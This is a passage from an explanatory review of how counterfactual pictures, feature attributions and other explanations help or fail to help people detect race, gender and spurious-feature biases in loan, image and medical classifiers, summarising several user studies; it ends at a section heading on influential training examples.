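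Wachter and colleagues computed counterfactual explanations for a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, previous grade average and entrance-exam score. Each counterfactual showed what would have to change for a student to get an average prediction. The network predicted below-average grades for one Black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. The counterfactual was a white student with a grade average of 3.4 and an exam score of 33.4. The result depends heavily on how they measured the distance between a student and the counterfactual. When they used raw units, the same student's counterfactual had a grade average of 5.3, far outside the normal range.

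A counterfactual that changes race shows that race influenced the prediction, but Wachter and colleagues warn that one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. The counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged, although the same network scored them and its predictions depended on race. Wachter and colleagues add that showing an influence of race does not by itself prove illegal discrimination, since the law may allow a justification.

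Counterfactuals never provide this kind of evidence when bias works through a proxy. Ana's counterfactual names her college, but the search that produced it cannot flag college as a suspicious input. The absence of gender from her explanation does not show that the lender is unbiased. Wachter and colleagues doubted that explanations of individual decisions could do much to enforce fairness, and thought large-scale statistical analysis was likely to be better at uncovering systematic bias. They also cited a finding by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues that relying mainly on features people considered fair made algorithms slightly more racist, as well as less accurate.

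### Can anyone say what would have been different?

Kasirzadeh and Smart object to both kinds of counterfactuals about race and gender. Their example is the claim that a lender would have approved Nora if she had not been Latina. They argue that we need to know what race is before we can judge this claim, and that the main theories of race fit badly with the idea of changing it. Skeptics hold that races do not exist, so there is nothing to change. Constructivists hold that history, social forces and political power created racial categories, so race is not a trait we can swap while the rest of the person stays the same. The swap is straightforward only if race is a set of biological traits, a theory that Kasirzadeh and Smart consider scientifically outdated and harmful.

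Kusner and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that experimenters can change how people perceive someone's race. Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that there is no agreed perception of race either. Kusner and colleagues' reply still seems good enough for a narrow question, such as whether a model responds to the race field in a file. Goyal and colleagues mention a well-known study in which employers were more likely to call back applicants with white-sounding names than applicants with African-American-sounding names and otherwise identical CVs. We can learn how employers behaved from that study without a theory of race.

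The objection is much stronger against causal counterfactuals, because they have to specify what else in Nora's life would have been different. Kasirzadeh and Smart ask how anyone would know which of her characteristics do not depend on race. Philosophers often answer such questions by comparing the actual world with the most similar world in which the supposition is true, but similarity is vague. Most people would say that if Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, a nuclear war would have followed, yet a world after a nuclear war is very different from ours. Nora's most similar counterpart might likewise have the same neighbourhood, school and income, or might have grown up somewhere else. The comparison misses every proxy if all of these stay the same, and if some change, the answer depends on whose causal model we use, as it did for Beth.

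Kasirzadeh and Smart conclude that designers should disclose which theory of race they adopted, whom they consulted, what they held fixed and whether a different method would reverse the answer. Auditors can get a clear answer by changing one input, but this misses proxies. A causal counterfactual can find them, but it relies on disputable assumptions.

### An experiment with gender and with colleges

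People who read explanations may not need a formal causal model to notice bias through a proxy. Knowing that only women attend a certain college could be enough. Goyal and colleagues presented an experiment at a conference in March 2024 that tested whether people make that connection.

The study recruited 369 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and kept 350 after excluding those who failed attention checks. In one group, 119 participants saw each applicant's gender and worked with a model that used it. The other 231 saw each applicant's university instead and worked with a model that used the university. Some participants in each group got explanations and others did not.

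The researchers took about 14,000 small loans from the lending website Prosper and trained logistic regressions on 70% of them. Participants saw five of the original inputs: loan amount, purpose, occupation, employment status and state. The researchers assigned each borrower a gender and then a university to match, choosing among women's and mixed liberal arts colleges with similar rankings so that prestige would not explain the penalty. The association with gender was at least 0.417 for university, on a scale from 0 to 1, and at most 0.082 for the other categories that participants saw.

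The explanation was a bar chart of feature attributions, with blue bars pointing towards on-time repayment and red bars towards late repayment. Participants judged ten applicants and then answered a survey, and nobody mentioned fairness to them until they had finished judging. Everyone then read a disclosure that the model had predicted on-time repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women, which failed the four-fifths rule. About half of those who worked with the university model also saw a chart of how strongly each college was associated with men or women. The others read only that models can discriminate through proxies, with zip code and race as the example. Participants then judged ten more applicants and answered the survey again.

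The table gives the estimated effects. The fairness rating is how strongly participants agreed, on a five-point scale, that the system was fair across genders. "Cited unfairness" is the share of participants who cited unfairness toward one gender as a reason for disagreeing with the model. Parity is the ratio of women to men whom participants judged likely to repay on time. An asterisk marks effects statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

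| Comparison | Bias | Fairness rating | Cited unfairness | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations, compared with none | Direct | −0.89* | +0.33* | −0.13* |
| | Indirect | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.10* |
| Bias disclosed, no explanations | Direct | −0.29 | +0.10 | +0.09 |
| | Indirect | −0.21 | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| Bias and college chart disclosed, no explanations | Indirect | −0.42* | +0.16* | +0.06 |
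| Bias disclosed, with explanations | Direct | −0.01 | +0.07 | +0.09 |
| | Indirect | −0.43* | +0.03 | +0.10* |
| Bias and college chart disclosed, with explanations | Indirect | −0.66* | +0.22* | +0.16* |
| Explanations and bias disclosure, compared with neither | Direct | −1.01* | +0.47* | +0.01 |
| | Indirect | −0.27* | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Explanations and both disclosures, compared with neither | Indirect | −0.46* | +0.15* | +0.03 |

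### Seeing the bias and following it anyway

Before the disclosure, explanations helped people notice direct bias. Ratings fell by 0.89 points, and a third more of the participants cited unfairness. When the bias went through the university, explanations neither lowered ratings nor led more participants to cite unfairness. The university groups were about twice as large as the gender groups, so a lack of participants doesn't explain the difference. Given the standard error of 0.088, the true effect on ratings in the university case was probably between a drop of 0.06 and a rise of 0.28, which rules out a drop anywhere near 0.89.

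But explanations lowered parity in the decisions of both groups, including the one that had noticed the bias. With the gender model, the share of women whom participants judged likely to repay on time fell by 13 percentage points. Each participant judged five women, so this is about two fewer favorable judgments for every three participants. With the university model, the share fell by 7 points. The changes for men were not significant.

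Explanations also made participants more accurate, by four points with gender and two with the university. This doesn't show that they decided more fairly, because the researchers had built the bias into the repayment records and agreeing with it therefore counted as accurate.

Participants' written comments suggest how this happened. Those who saw a chart with a gender bar often wrote that they had tried to ignore gender. Those who saw the university without a chart relied on their own opinions, and one had never heard of Kenyon College. Some who saw it with a chart adopted the model's opinion, apparently because they took the red bar to mean that women's colleges were bad. They wrote that applicants from these colleges "didn't go to a good college", and praised the mixed colleges. In the university group, explanations also made the model seem much more predictable (+0.69), even though participants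 missed what was wrong with its outputs. People who already trusted AI were less likely to notice the indirect bias, but their trust made no significant difference to whether they noticed the direct bias.

Disclosure helped most when participants had both the explanations and the college chart; with both, ratings of the university model fell by 0.66 and parity rose by 0.16. The college chart without explanations lowered ratings by 0.42, but participants did not decide significantly more fairly. One participant thought Bryn Mawr was a women's college and worried about discrimination, but did not know how to find it in the information on screen. Disclosure changed little for the gender model, presumably because people with explanations had already noticed the bias.

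The gain in parity looks much less impressive given the last three rows of the table. People who got both explanations and disclosures rated the university model as less fair than people who got neither, but their decisions had almost the same parity. The disclosures seem mainly to have undone the harm from the explanations. Goyal and colleagues therefore recommend the combination for helping people notice indirect bias, but not for making decisions fairer. In every condition, people working with the model decided more fairly than the model did alone.

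The experiment's design limits what we can conclude about detection. Every model was biased, so the experiment could not measure false alarms, and participants might have marked down a harmless model that listed gender with a weight near zero. Nobody went through the second round without a disclosure, so practice could explain some of the change between rounds. The low ratings after disclosure are weak evidence that participants noticed anything, since they had just read that the model failed a legal test for discrimination. In practice, someone would have to find the bias and measure the link between colleges and gender before writing such a disclosure, and the explanations would play no part in that.

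### Do low fairness ratings lead to better overrides?

Parity doesn't measure whether participants reversed the right decisions. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022; final version 2024) examined this with a task that has correct answers. The 600 participants read 14 short online biographies, each shown with an AI recommendation, and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher.

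The researchers trained two models on separate vocabularies. One used words related to the jobs, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The other used words that predict gender, from pronouns and "husband" to less obvious ones such as "dance" and "engineering". They chose biographies for which both models gave the same recommendation. One group saw the job-related words highlighted, another saw the gendered words highlighted, and a third saw only the recommendations, so any difference between the groups came from the highlighting. The AI was wrong about six of the 14 people, and every error matched a stereotype. It mistook three female professors for teachers and three male teachers for professors.

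On average, participants rated the gendered version 2.54 out of 5 for fairness and the job-related version 3.53. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary by Gallaga, reports that they also overrode the gendered version 4.5 percentage points more often. People who gave the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of recommendations, compared with 31% for those who gave the highest. However, Schoeffer and colleagues asked for the ratings after the task, so some people may have rated the AI as unfair because they had often disagreed with it.

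Highlighting gendered words made people more likely to override recommendations, but no better at telling wrong ones from right ones. As ratings fell, overrides of wrong and right recommendations rose at about the same rate. Accuracy was 59.5% without explanations, 58.0% with gendered words highlighted and 56.9% with job-related words highlighted, and the differences were not significant. Accepting every recommendation would have given an accuracy of 57.1%.

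Decisions still became fairer by one measure, the gap between how often people mistook women and men professors for teachers. Without explanations, they made this mistake about 41.3% of the women and 21.9% of the men. Highlighting gendered words cut the gap from 19.3 percentage points to 9.7, both because people made fewer of these mistakes about women and because they made more about men. When the AI called a woman a teacher, people were more likely to overrule it, whether or not it was right. An employer who cared only about equal error rates might welcome this, but a man who lost an opportunity because of it could reasonably object.

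Job-related highlights had the opposite effect and widened the gaps. Nothing on the screen looked improper, so people went along with recommendations that matched the stereotypes. This may be the study's most worrying result about proxies, because the highlights accurately showed that the model used only relevant words, yet they reassured people about incorrect, biased recommendations. Designers can also deliberately construct explanations that conceal a model's bias.

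The bias was easier to recognise in the gendered version than in Goyal and colleagues' university model, because people need no special knowledge to interpret a highlighted "she" or "husband". The results for the gendered version therefore show what people do when the bias is fairly obvious, but are less informative about whether they would recognise "dance" as a proxy on its own.

### When using race pays

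A 2023 experiment found that explanations increased unfairness even when the researchers openly pointed out race. In *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, Wang, Liang and Yin had people act as travel agents bidding for one-night stays in New York. Each listing gave 21 details about the home and its host, including the host's race. A bid succeeded if it was at least the host's secret asking price. The participant then earned half the difference between the client's budget and the bid, so they earned the most by guessing the asking price exactly.

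The analysis covered 459 participants. Some bid unaided. The rest saw a price prediction from an AI model with either low or high racial bias, with or without an explanation. The explanation coloured each detail red if it raised the predicted price and blue if it lowered it. With the high-bias model, it consistently showed that having a Black host lowered the prediction by a relatively large amount.

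Two of the listings differed in little except the host's race. After participants bid on one, they read that it was no longer available but that a host of a different race had a very similar place nearby. Among people who saw predictions without explanations, the median bid was the same for both hosts. With explanations, the median bid for the Black host was lower by 3.6% of the budget, or about $7 of $200 (p = 0.032). Explanations also widened the gap across all ten listings (p = 0.025). These figures average over both models, and across the ten listings the model's own bias had a larger effect than the explanations did. When participants later bid without the AI, the groups no longer differed significantly.

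Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanations led people to justify the bias as a hidden pattern that the AI had found in the data. They did not ask whether participants thought the AI was unfair, so we don't know how many noticed the bias and used it anyway. The payments gave participants a reason to use it, because race did help predict the asking price. In the real listings, comparable homes averaged $134.60 a night with Black hosts and $161.80 with white hosts. A participant who saw the blue highlight could have taken it as a useful tip. Without any such incentive, one participant in the study by Goyal and colleagues expressed a similar attitude: "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

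### Would counterfactuals have done better?

All three experiments used feature attributions, so any conclusion about counterfactuals or similar cases is an inference. There is little reason to expect counterfactuals to make a proxy easier to notice. Readers need the same knowledge about an applicant's college to recognize it as a proxy, whether they see a red bar beside its name or learn that the applicant would have got a loan with a degree from another college. The counterfactual may draw more attention to the college by showing that it was decisive, but only for applicants near the threshold.

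Counterfactuals might be more useful after people have noticed the bias. Goyal and colleagues think that participants who knew about the bias still lacked the information to decide which predictions to reverse. They saw one applicant at a time, so they could not compare the women and choose the strongest. The attributions contained part of the answer, but participants had to remove the biased bar and add up the rest, and some did not. One participant saw "more negatives than positives" in the chart and agreed that a woman would repay late, but without the gender bar the positives would have outweighed the negatives. Others could not remember which colleges were mixed.

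With a counterfactual, readers don't have to do that arithmetic themselves. If it showed that the model would have predicted on-time repayment for the same applicant with a degree from a mixed college, a participant who had seen the college chart would know to reconsider the prediction. Testing this would require a group that sees counterfactuals, to compare with the group that sees bar charts. It would also require a second model with no penalty for women's colleges, so that the researchers could also count how often people reversed predictions that had nothing to do with gender.

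## Can people find an image model's biases from counterfactual pictures?

To make a counterfactual for an image, software has to draw a new version of the picture that gets a different prediction, because an image has no field for gender or college that a program could change. The viewer then has to work out what is different, which is harder than reading that Ana would have got the loan with another degree. But a counterfactual picture can show whether an animal's colour, shape or posture mattered. A heat map can only highlight the animal's body, because all three occupy the same pixels.

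In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (2022), Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues tested whether people can find an image model's biases from counterfactual pictures. They noted that people often find biases without an explanation tool. For example, Twitter users discovered that the site's image-cropping algorithm favoured white people over people of colour. The study therefore compared explanations with a plain grid of images sorted by the model's output.

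### Encode, move, decode

Sixt and colleagues generated their counterfactuals with an invertible neural network, which keeps enough information to run backwards and rebuild a picture from its internal numbers. An ordinary classifier can't do this because it discards detail while making its prediction.

The process starts by encoding the picture. The network *φ* turns a picture *x* into a list of features *z*, and a linear classifier turns the features into a score:

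$$z = \varphi(x), \qquad f(x) = w^T z + b$$

The weights *w* work like the weights in the example of Ana's lender, except that the features have no names. The sign of the score determines the predicted class, and a score far from zero means the prediction has high confidence.

The next step is to move the features along the weight vector by adding *w* multiplied by a step size α. Running the network backwards then decodes the result into a new picture:

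$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}(z + \alpha w)$$

Because the classifier is linear, the effect on the score is easy to calculate:

$$w^T(z + \alpha w) + b = f(x) + \alpha\, w^T w$$

We therefore set α to (*y′* − *f*(*x*)) / *wᵀw* to reach a chosen score *y′*. Wachter and colleagues' method had to search for a counterfactual, but here one calculation is enough. Moving along *w* also reaches the new score by the shortest straight-line distance in feature space.

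The same arithmetic works on Ana's original loan application if we skip the encoding and use the four inputs as features. The weights are 1 for income, −2 for the loan, −5 for late payments and −6 for being a woman, so *wᵀw* is 1 + 4 + 25 + 36 = 66. Ana needs three more points, so α is 3/66, or about 0.045. Her income rises by about 45 dollars, her loan falls by about 91 dollars, her late payments fall from 1 to 0.77 and "woman" falls from 1 to 0.73.

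Moving along the weight vector changes features by degrees. This suits pictures, because an animal can become slightly redder or rounder, but it would explain a loan decision poorly, because an applicant can't be 73% a woman. It also changes every feature that has a weight, wherever the case started. This is an advantage over the counterfactuals in the experiment by Dodge and colleagues, which mentioned race only for defendants near the threshold. The drawback is that everything changes at once, so the viewer can't tell how much each change contributed.

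Other methods draw the pictures with a separately trained generator, which may add details that the classifier ignores or leave out details that it uses. An invertible network avoids this mismatch because its decoder is the exact inverse of the classifier's encoder. It can still produce unrealistic pictures, so Sixt and colleagues trained the network both to classify correctly and to match the overall distribution of the training pictures.

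### Two invented animals

The pictures came from Two4Two, a program the researchers wrote to draw two abstract animals, Peeky and Stretchy. Each animal is made of eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs points inward on a Peeky and outward on a Stretchy. The position of these legs ranges from 0 to 1, and an animal between 0.48 and 0.52 is equally likely to be either kind. This overlap encourages the model to learn other clues during training.

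The researchers planted two biases, one in colour and one in the shape of the blocks. Among the ambiguous animals, Stretchies were more likely to be red and Peekies blue, so colour helped the model classify them when their legs did not. Clear Peekies had mostly cubic blocks and clear Stretchies mostly round ones, but block shape was random among the ambiguous animals and so added no information. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the class.

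A model may not use a bias planted in its data, so the researchers checked by changing one attribute at a time and measuring how the model's output changed. The model was 96.7% accurate on test images.

| Attribute | Right answer | Predictions that flipped | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs' position | Relevant | 41.7% | 0.933 |
| Colour | Relevant | 7.1% | 0.751 |
| Shape | Relevant | 3.9% | 0.307 |
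| Background | Irrelevant | 2.6% | 0.006 |
| Posture (bending) | Irrelevant | 3.6% | 0.000 |

R² is the share of the variation in score changes that a straight-line relationship with the attribute explains. It is high for colour because making an animal redder consistently pushed the score towards Stretchy, and almost zero for the background because changing the background pushed the score in random directions.

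The difference between relevant and irrelevant attributes is therefore less clear than the right answers suggest. Bending the animal flipped almost as many predictions as changing its shape. Changing the background flipped 2.6% of predictions, slightly more than the 2.3% that changing race flipped in the model by Dodge and colleagues. A participant who called the background relevant was wrong if they meant it had a consistent effect, but changing it did alter some predictions.

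### What participants saw and were asked

Three groups of 80 people, recruited through Prolific, each got one type of explanation. All three saw 50 images in ten rows of five.

The grid group saw ordinary pictures of the animals, sorted into five columns from "very certain" Peeky, through "unsure", to "very certain" Stretchy. The counterfactual group saw the same five columns, but each row showed versions of a single animal at five different scores. The concept group saw example images with highlighted regions. Software had split the activity inside the network into ten patterns, and the researchers showed the five that correlated most with the score, though only weakly (0.21 to 0.34). The patterns had no names, unlike concepts that a person chooses beforehand, such as stripes.

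Participants then marked each of the five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the system and explained why, earning £0.40 for each correct answer. Sixt and colleagues had considered asking whether the model was fit for deployment, much like the question Adebayo and colleagues used. They rejected that question because people in early trials called a model fit even when they knew it was biased.

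All participants had a degree. They watched three short videos about the animals, machine learning and their type of explanation, and had to pass comprehension tests. The biases in the videos were different from those in the study, to avoid giving away the answers. Participants did not know which attributes were biased, but they could limit their search to the five on the list.

In a pilot with 50 people, 43 of whom remained after checks, the grid alone did not make the task too easy. Only 48.8% recognised that colour was relevant, while 86.0% recognised that the legs were.

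### Counterfactuals against the grid

Before the main study, the researchers registered their predictions that people would do better with counterfactuals than with the grid, and worse with concepts than with the grid. The analysis covered 192 people, and the table shows how many judged each attribute correctly. The last two rows are calculated from the published figures. Hits are the average for the three relevant attributes, and false alarms are the average of the errors on the two irrelevant ones.

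| | Counterfactuals (62 people) | Grid (71 people) | Concepts (59 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs' position | 100.0% | 85.9% | 45.8% |
| Colour | 82.3% | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Shape | 90.3% | 93.0% | 32.2% |
| Background | 79.0% | 95.8% | 18.6% |
| Posture | 71.0% | 70.4% | 32.2% |
| **Overall accuracy** | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |
| **Hits** (calculated) | 91% | 79% | 37% |
| **False alarms** (calculated) | 25% | 17% | 75% |

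Overall, people did not do significantly better with counterfactuals than with the grid (p = 0.441). Counterfactuals helped them find the colour bias (p = 0.033) and recognise that the legs mattered (p < 0.001), but made them worse at judging the background (p = 0.033). These single-attribute comparisons were not in the registered plan, though the researchers corrected them for multiple testing.

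Counterfactuals seem to have made people more willing to call an attribute relevant, but only slightly better at telling relevant attributes from irrelevant ones. Applying signal detection theory to the averages gives a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 2.0 for counterfactuals and 1.8 for the grid. The criterion (*c*) is −0.33 for counterfactuals, which indicates a tendency to answer "relevant", and 0.07 for the grid, which is close to neutral. These figures are rough because they pool different people and attributes.

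This leaning raises overall accuracy, since three of the five right answers were "relevant". Someone who called everything relevant would have scored 60%. If relevant and irrelevant attributes counted equally, counterfactuals' lead over the grid would shrink from 3.7 percentage points to about 1.7.

The exclusions may also have favoured counterfactuals. After reading the written answers, the researchers removed people who had copied the same text for every attribute or seriously misunderstood the task. They removed 18 people from the counterfactual group, 21 from the concept group and only 9 from the grid group. If counterfactuals are harder to understand, that is a drawback, and removing the people they confused hides it. If everyone removed had scored 50%, as if guessing, the average for all 80 people would have been about 77% in both the counterfactual group and the grid group.

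The grid's score differed more between the pilot (73.4%) and the main study (80.8%) than the two methods' scores differed from each other. A study of this size could easily miss a small advantage for counterfactuals, but there is little sign of a large one.

The result for concepts is stranger, because guessing would have given about 50%. Sixt and colleagues had expected concepts to do badly, since highlighting a region can't separate attributes that overlap. One participant complained that "every image had minimally the entire animal highlighted". This could explain why people were unsure about colour and shape, but not why four in five called the background relevant. Somebody should repeat this part of the study, with named concepts included, before concluding that concepts mislead people.

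### Faint backgrounds and blue Stretchies

The extra false alarms were all about the background, since the two groups did about equally well on posture. When the researchers rechecked the counterfactuals, they found that the background colour did change slightly along each row.

The researchers trained another network to read the attributes from a picture and used it to measure the changes. From one end of a row to the other, the legs' position changed by 0.662 on average, shape by 0.624 and colour by 0.440. The background changed by 0.045, about a tenth as much as colour. Even so, 21 people in the counterfactual group mentioned a change in the background, and 12 of them concluded that it was relevant. One wrote that "the background color changes in every case". Another nine saw a change but thought it too small to matter.

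About 13 people in this group got the background wrong, so nearly all of them had correctly seen a change but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. They had no good way to avoid this mistake, because counterfactuals are supposed to show what the model uses and nothing on the screen indicated how large a change had to be to count. The size of a change is also not a reliable guide, since shape changed more than colour in the counterfactuals although the model relied more on colour.

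Participants usually missed the colour bias for a different reason. Many expected a relevant attribute to fit every image. One person in the grid group dismissed colour because "there are blue stretchy and also blue peeky animals". But the model used colour as an imperfect clue, and most people who expected a perfect fit missed the bias. Others thought in terms of probability. One participant in the counterfactual group wrote that Peeky was "more likely to be blue" and added that this was not always true.

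This mistake is easy to make with the grid because colour was informative mainly for the few animals with ambiguous legs, and each column shows only ten unrelated animals. In a counterfactual row, the same animal changes colour as the score changes, so a reader can see the tendency without counting. The same mistake would matter in hiring, where a recruiter who saw that a model had accepted several women might conclude that it ignored gender.

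### Changing one attribute at a time

A better generator might remove the faint background changes and show each attribute separately. *Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) introduced StylEx, a system designed to separate the attributes. It uses StyleGAN2, a network that generates realistic pictures from a set of adjustable numbers. Changing one of these numbers may enlarge a cat's pupils or add glasses to a face.

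StylEx trains the picture generator together with an encoder and penalises the generator if the classifier responds differently to a picture and its generated copy. This forces the generator to draw the details the classifier uses. A search program then changes each number for many pictures and measures the average effect on the classifier's output. It selects the number with the largest effect, sets aside the pictures where that change had a large enough effect, and repeats the search on the rest. The viewer gets a list of attributes and an animation of each.

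Lang and colleagues tested whether people could recognise these attributes. Participants watched two animations of one attribute, then chose which of two others showed the same attribute. They chose correctly 91.6% to 98.3% of the time, depending on the classifier, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Other participants described each change in one to four words. For the attribute that most affected a classifier of perceived age, all of them used the word "glasses".

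That result is promising for detection, because someone who can name "glasses" can ask whether an age classifier should use them. But the study did not test whether people could tell which attributes the classifier relied on. All the StylEx attributes in the test affected the classifier, so there was no equivalent of the irrelevant background for participants to flag by mistake. Sixt and colleagues criticise tests of this kind because people can recognise a change in a picture without any insight into the model.

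A short list of attributes can also leave out a flaw. Changing up to ten attributes flipped the perceived-age classifier's prediction for 93.9% of pictures, but flipped a cat-versus-dog classifier's prediction for only 25.0%. It took 40 attributes to reach 94% with the cat-versus-dog classifier, so a viewer who studied only ten would miss some of what affected its predictions, which could include a spurious feature.

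The generator's training matters even more in medicine. For a classifier of retinal scans, changing StylEx's ten attributes flipped every prediction. When Lang and colleagues trained the generator without the classifier, it drew only healthy retinas, and changing the attributes flipped no predictions. People cannot detect a flaw from pictures if the generator cannot draw the relevant feature.

Some evidence suggests that clearer counterfactuals teach people more. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) tested whether people could learn to tell bird species apart using counterfactuals that swap parts of one bird for parts of another. They learned better when the swapped parts matched, such as a wing for a wing. The researchers chose pictures where their own method matched parts better than its rivals did, so the experiment shows that matching matters but not how much the method would usually help.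 The participants were also learning about birds, which is easier to check than what a classifier has learned.

### True and false counterfactuals

Viewers may not need to name the feature. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) distinguishes true from false counterfactuals. Its example is a model that classifies faces as smiling or not. The training pictures carried a watermark that was usually bolder on smiling faces, so the model learned to use the watermark.

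Suppose software alters a picture of an unsmiling face until the model predicts "smiling". The counterfactual is true if the person in the new picture is smiling, and false if the mouth is the same and only a watermark has become bolder. "False" here means that the new label doesn't match the picture. A false counterfactual may still be an accurate explanation, because the model does respond to the watermark.

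This gives the viewer an easier task, because they only have to say whether the person is smiling and can do that without noticing the watermark. Feedback accuracy is the share of counterfactuals that a viewer judges to be true. A share near 1 means the model separates the classes by the same features as the viewer.

A low share can occur even when the model has not learned a shortcut, because many networks change their prediction after tiny alterations that look like random noise, and a viewer would say that the altered picture still shows the original class. Delzer and Bender therefore list several requirements for a good counterfactual. The change should be small but visible, the altered picture should still look like the training data, and only one concept should differ from the original. Counterfactuals for the same picture should vary enough to cover everything the model uses.

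Their preferred method uses a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise. It uses a smoothed copy of the classifier to guide its changes and avoid meaningless ones. Once it has changed one feature, it blocks that change so that the next counterfactual has to change something else.

Each counterfactual must change only one concept if people are to judge whole pictures. In the counterfactuals by Sixt and colleagues, the legs moved along with the colour. A viewer asked whether a Peeky had become a Stretchy would usually say yes, so the counterfactual would count as true even though the model also used colour. The test works best when the model relies only on the spurious feature, as with the watermark.

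Delzer and Bender use the judgements to repair models. They add the false counterfactuals to the training data with their original labels, which makes the watermark a weaker predictor of the label. This was the most consistently effective repair method in their comparison. In practice a human expert would judge the pictures, but an unbiased model can replace the expert in large experiments, so successful repairs don't show how well people judge.

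In an earlier study, *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked people a similar question. They showed 34 people pictures altered to change a model's prediction and asked whether, for example, a cat was still a cat. Most agreed that it was. But the method was designed to keep the class the same, so someone who always agreed would have done well. A proper test would mix true and false counterfactuals and count both kinds of error.

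### Dermatologists examine five classifiers

Experts know which features should matter, so they might do better than the participants who judged Peeky and Stretchy. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues asked two dermatologists to examine counterfactuals for five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lookalikes. Two of the classifiers came from publicly available smartphone apps.

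For each photograph, a generator drew a version that the classifier called benign and one it called malignant. The dermatologists compared these two versions with each other. If the generator slightly blurred every picture, for example, both versions would be blurry, so the blur would not stand out as a difference.

DeGrave and colleagues also changed the generator's training to prevent irrelevant alterations like the faint backgrounds in Two4Two. In the earlier version of their method, a second network checked whether each picture resembled real pictures with the desired prediction. If most photographs that a classifier called malignant contained a ruler, the generator would learn to add rulers even if the classifier ignored them. In the revised version, the second network checks only whether the picture looks real, so training no longer rewards the generator for adding a ruler.

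The dermatologists saw the pairs in random order and did not know which classifier was involved or which picture it had called malignant. For each pair, they chose the picture that looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words. After each dermatologist had reviewed 100 pairs, the researchers turned these descriptions into a list to speed up the rest, but the dermatologists could still add new ones. This test is harder than marking five listed attributes because nobody told the dermatologists what might be wrong.

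The dermatologists found many features that make medical sense. Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, and it usually made the classifier more likely to predict melanoma, as it would a doctor. But the dermatologists also noticed differences outside the lesion, including hair, skin texture and a pink tint across the whole picture. The tint probably reflects lighting or camera settings.

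DeGrave and colleagues checked the effect of the pink tint independently by shifting the colour of all 20,260 photographs in one collection and running the classifiers again. As the counterfactuals had suggested, making the pictures pinker shifted the output of the classifier DeepDerm towards benign and that of Scanoma, one of the apps, towards malignant. This is good evidence that the dermatologists had found a real dependence. The researchers could not check most other features this way, because no standard technique changes, say, a pigment pattern and nothing else.

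Scanoma also shows the limits of judging only whether a counterfactual is true. Of the five classifiers, it best matched the dermatologists' judgments of which picture in a pair looked more malignant, but its output also depended on the pink tint and the texture of the surrounding skin. Its counterfactuals could look right to a doctor because the lesion had changed in a sensible way, even though irrelevant features had changed too.

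Some findings were ambiguous even to experts. In photographs from ordinary cameras, the malignant versions often had darker surrounding skin. The classifiers may treat dark skin as a sign of cancer, or they may respond to shadows and exposure. The generator may have mixed skin tone with lighting, and DeGrave and colleagues could not separate them. Either explanation would be a concern, partly because cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately.

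Hair is another doubtful case. Roxana Daneshjou, a senior author of the study, suggests in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that a classifier's training data might have contained many melanomas on hairy skin, which would make hair a spurious feature. But hair can also indicate where on the body a lesion is, which might be useful. The counterfactuals showed that hair affected predictions, but the doctors still had to decide whether the classifier should use it.

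The study took a lot of work. At the reported pace of 20 pairs in half an hour, each dermatologist would have needed about 24 hours to get through the 960 pairs, which came from 192 photographs and five classifiers. Each of the ten generators took between a week and a month to train on one graphics card.

We can't compare the dermatologists' success with that of the Two4Two participants. The researchers had not planted the flaws, so nobody knows how many the dermatologists missed or how many of the unchecked features were false alarms. The study also had no comparison group of dermatologists who saw real photographs sorted by each classifier's output. The revised generator should make fewer irrelevant changes, but only an experiment with a known flaw could measure how much that helps people.

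### More realistic pictures since 2025

Diffusion models have since made counterfactual pictures much more realistic, and most user studies have tested that realism. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals* (2025), eye specialists could hardly tell altered retinal images from real ones. In *RoentMod* (2025), radiologists judged whether edited chest X-rays looked real, showed the requested disease and otherwise stayed much the same.

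The last of these judgements is the most relevant to false alarms because it concerns unwanted changes. But the radiologists were judging a tool that adds a disease on request, not using its pictures to find out what a classifier had learned. Realism alone could even make unwanted changes harder to dismiss, because a viewer can ignore an obvious drawing error, while a plausible change in the background looks like part of the explanation.

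*DEXTER* (2025) comes closer to bias detection. Its system uses a diffusion model to generate pictures of what a classifier responds to. These are not strictly counterfactuals because they do not start from a particular image. For example, the system revealed that a classifier of dog sleds relied on spurious features. In the user study, 100 online workers judged how well the pictures matched what the classifier focused on, and whether they matched in features such as colour and shape or in context. A worker could therefore rate a picture of a spurious feature highly without realising that the classifier should not use that feature.

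Other researchers use software, rather than people, to detect biases. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026), a program compares a classifier's predictions for original and altered X-rays to expose shortcuts that accuracy scores miss. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) instead presents pictures meant for clinicians who need to understand how a model fails, but leaves to future work whether clinicians find them useful for auditing.

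## Do influential training examples reveal what a model learned wrongly?

A training-point ranking shows which training examples pushed a model towards a prediction, while a counterfactual or a heat map shows how the finished model responds to an input. If an arthritis model relies on a hospital's tag, its predictions for tagged X-rays should depend heavily on other tagged X-rays, and a doctor who looked through the most influential ones might notice the tag. This requires the software to identify the influential X-rays correctly and the doctor to see what they have in common.

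### Estimating influence without retraining

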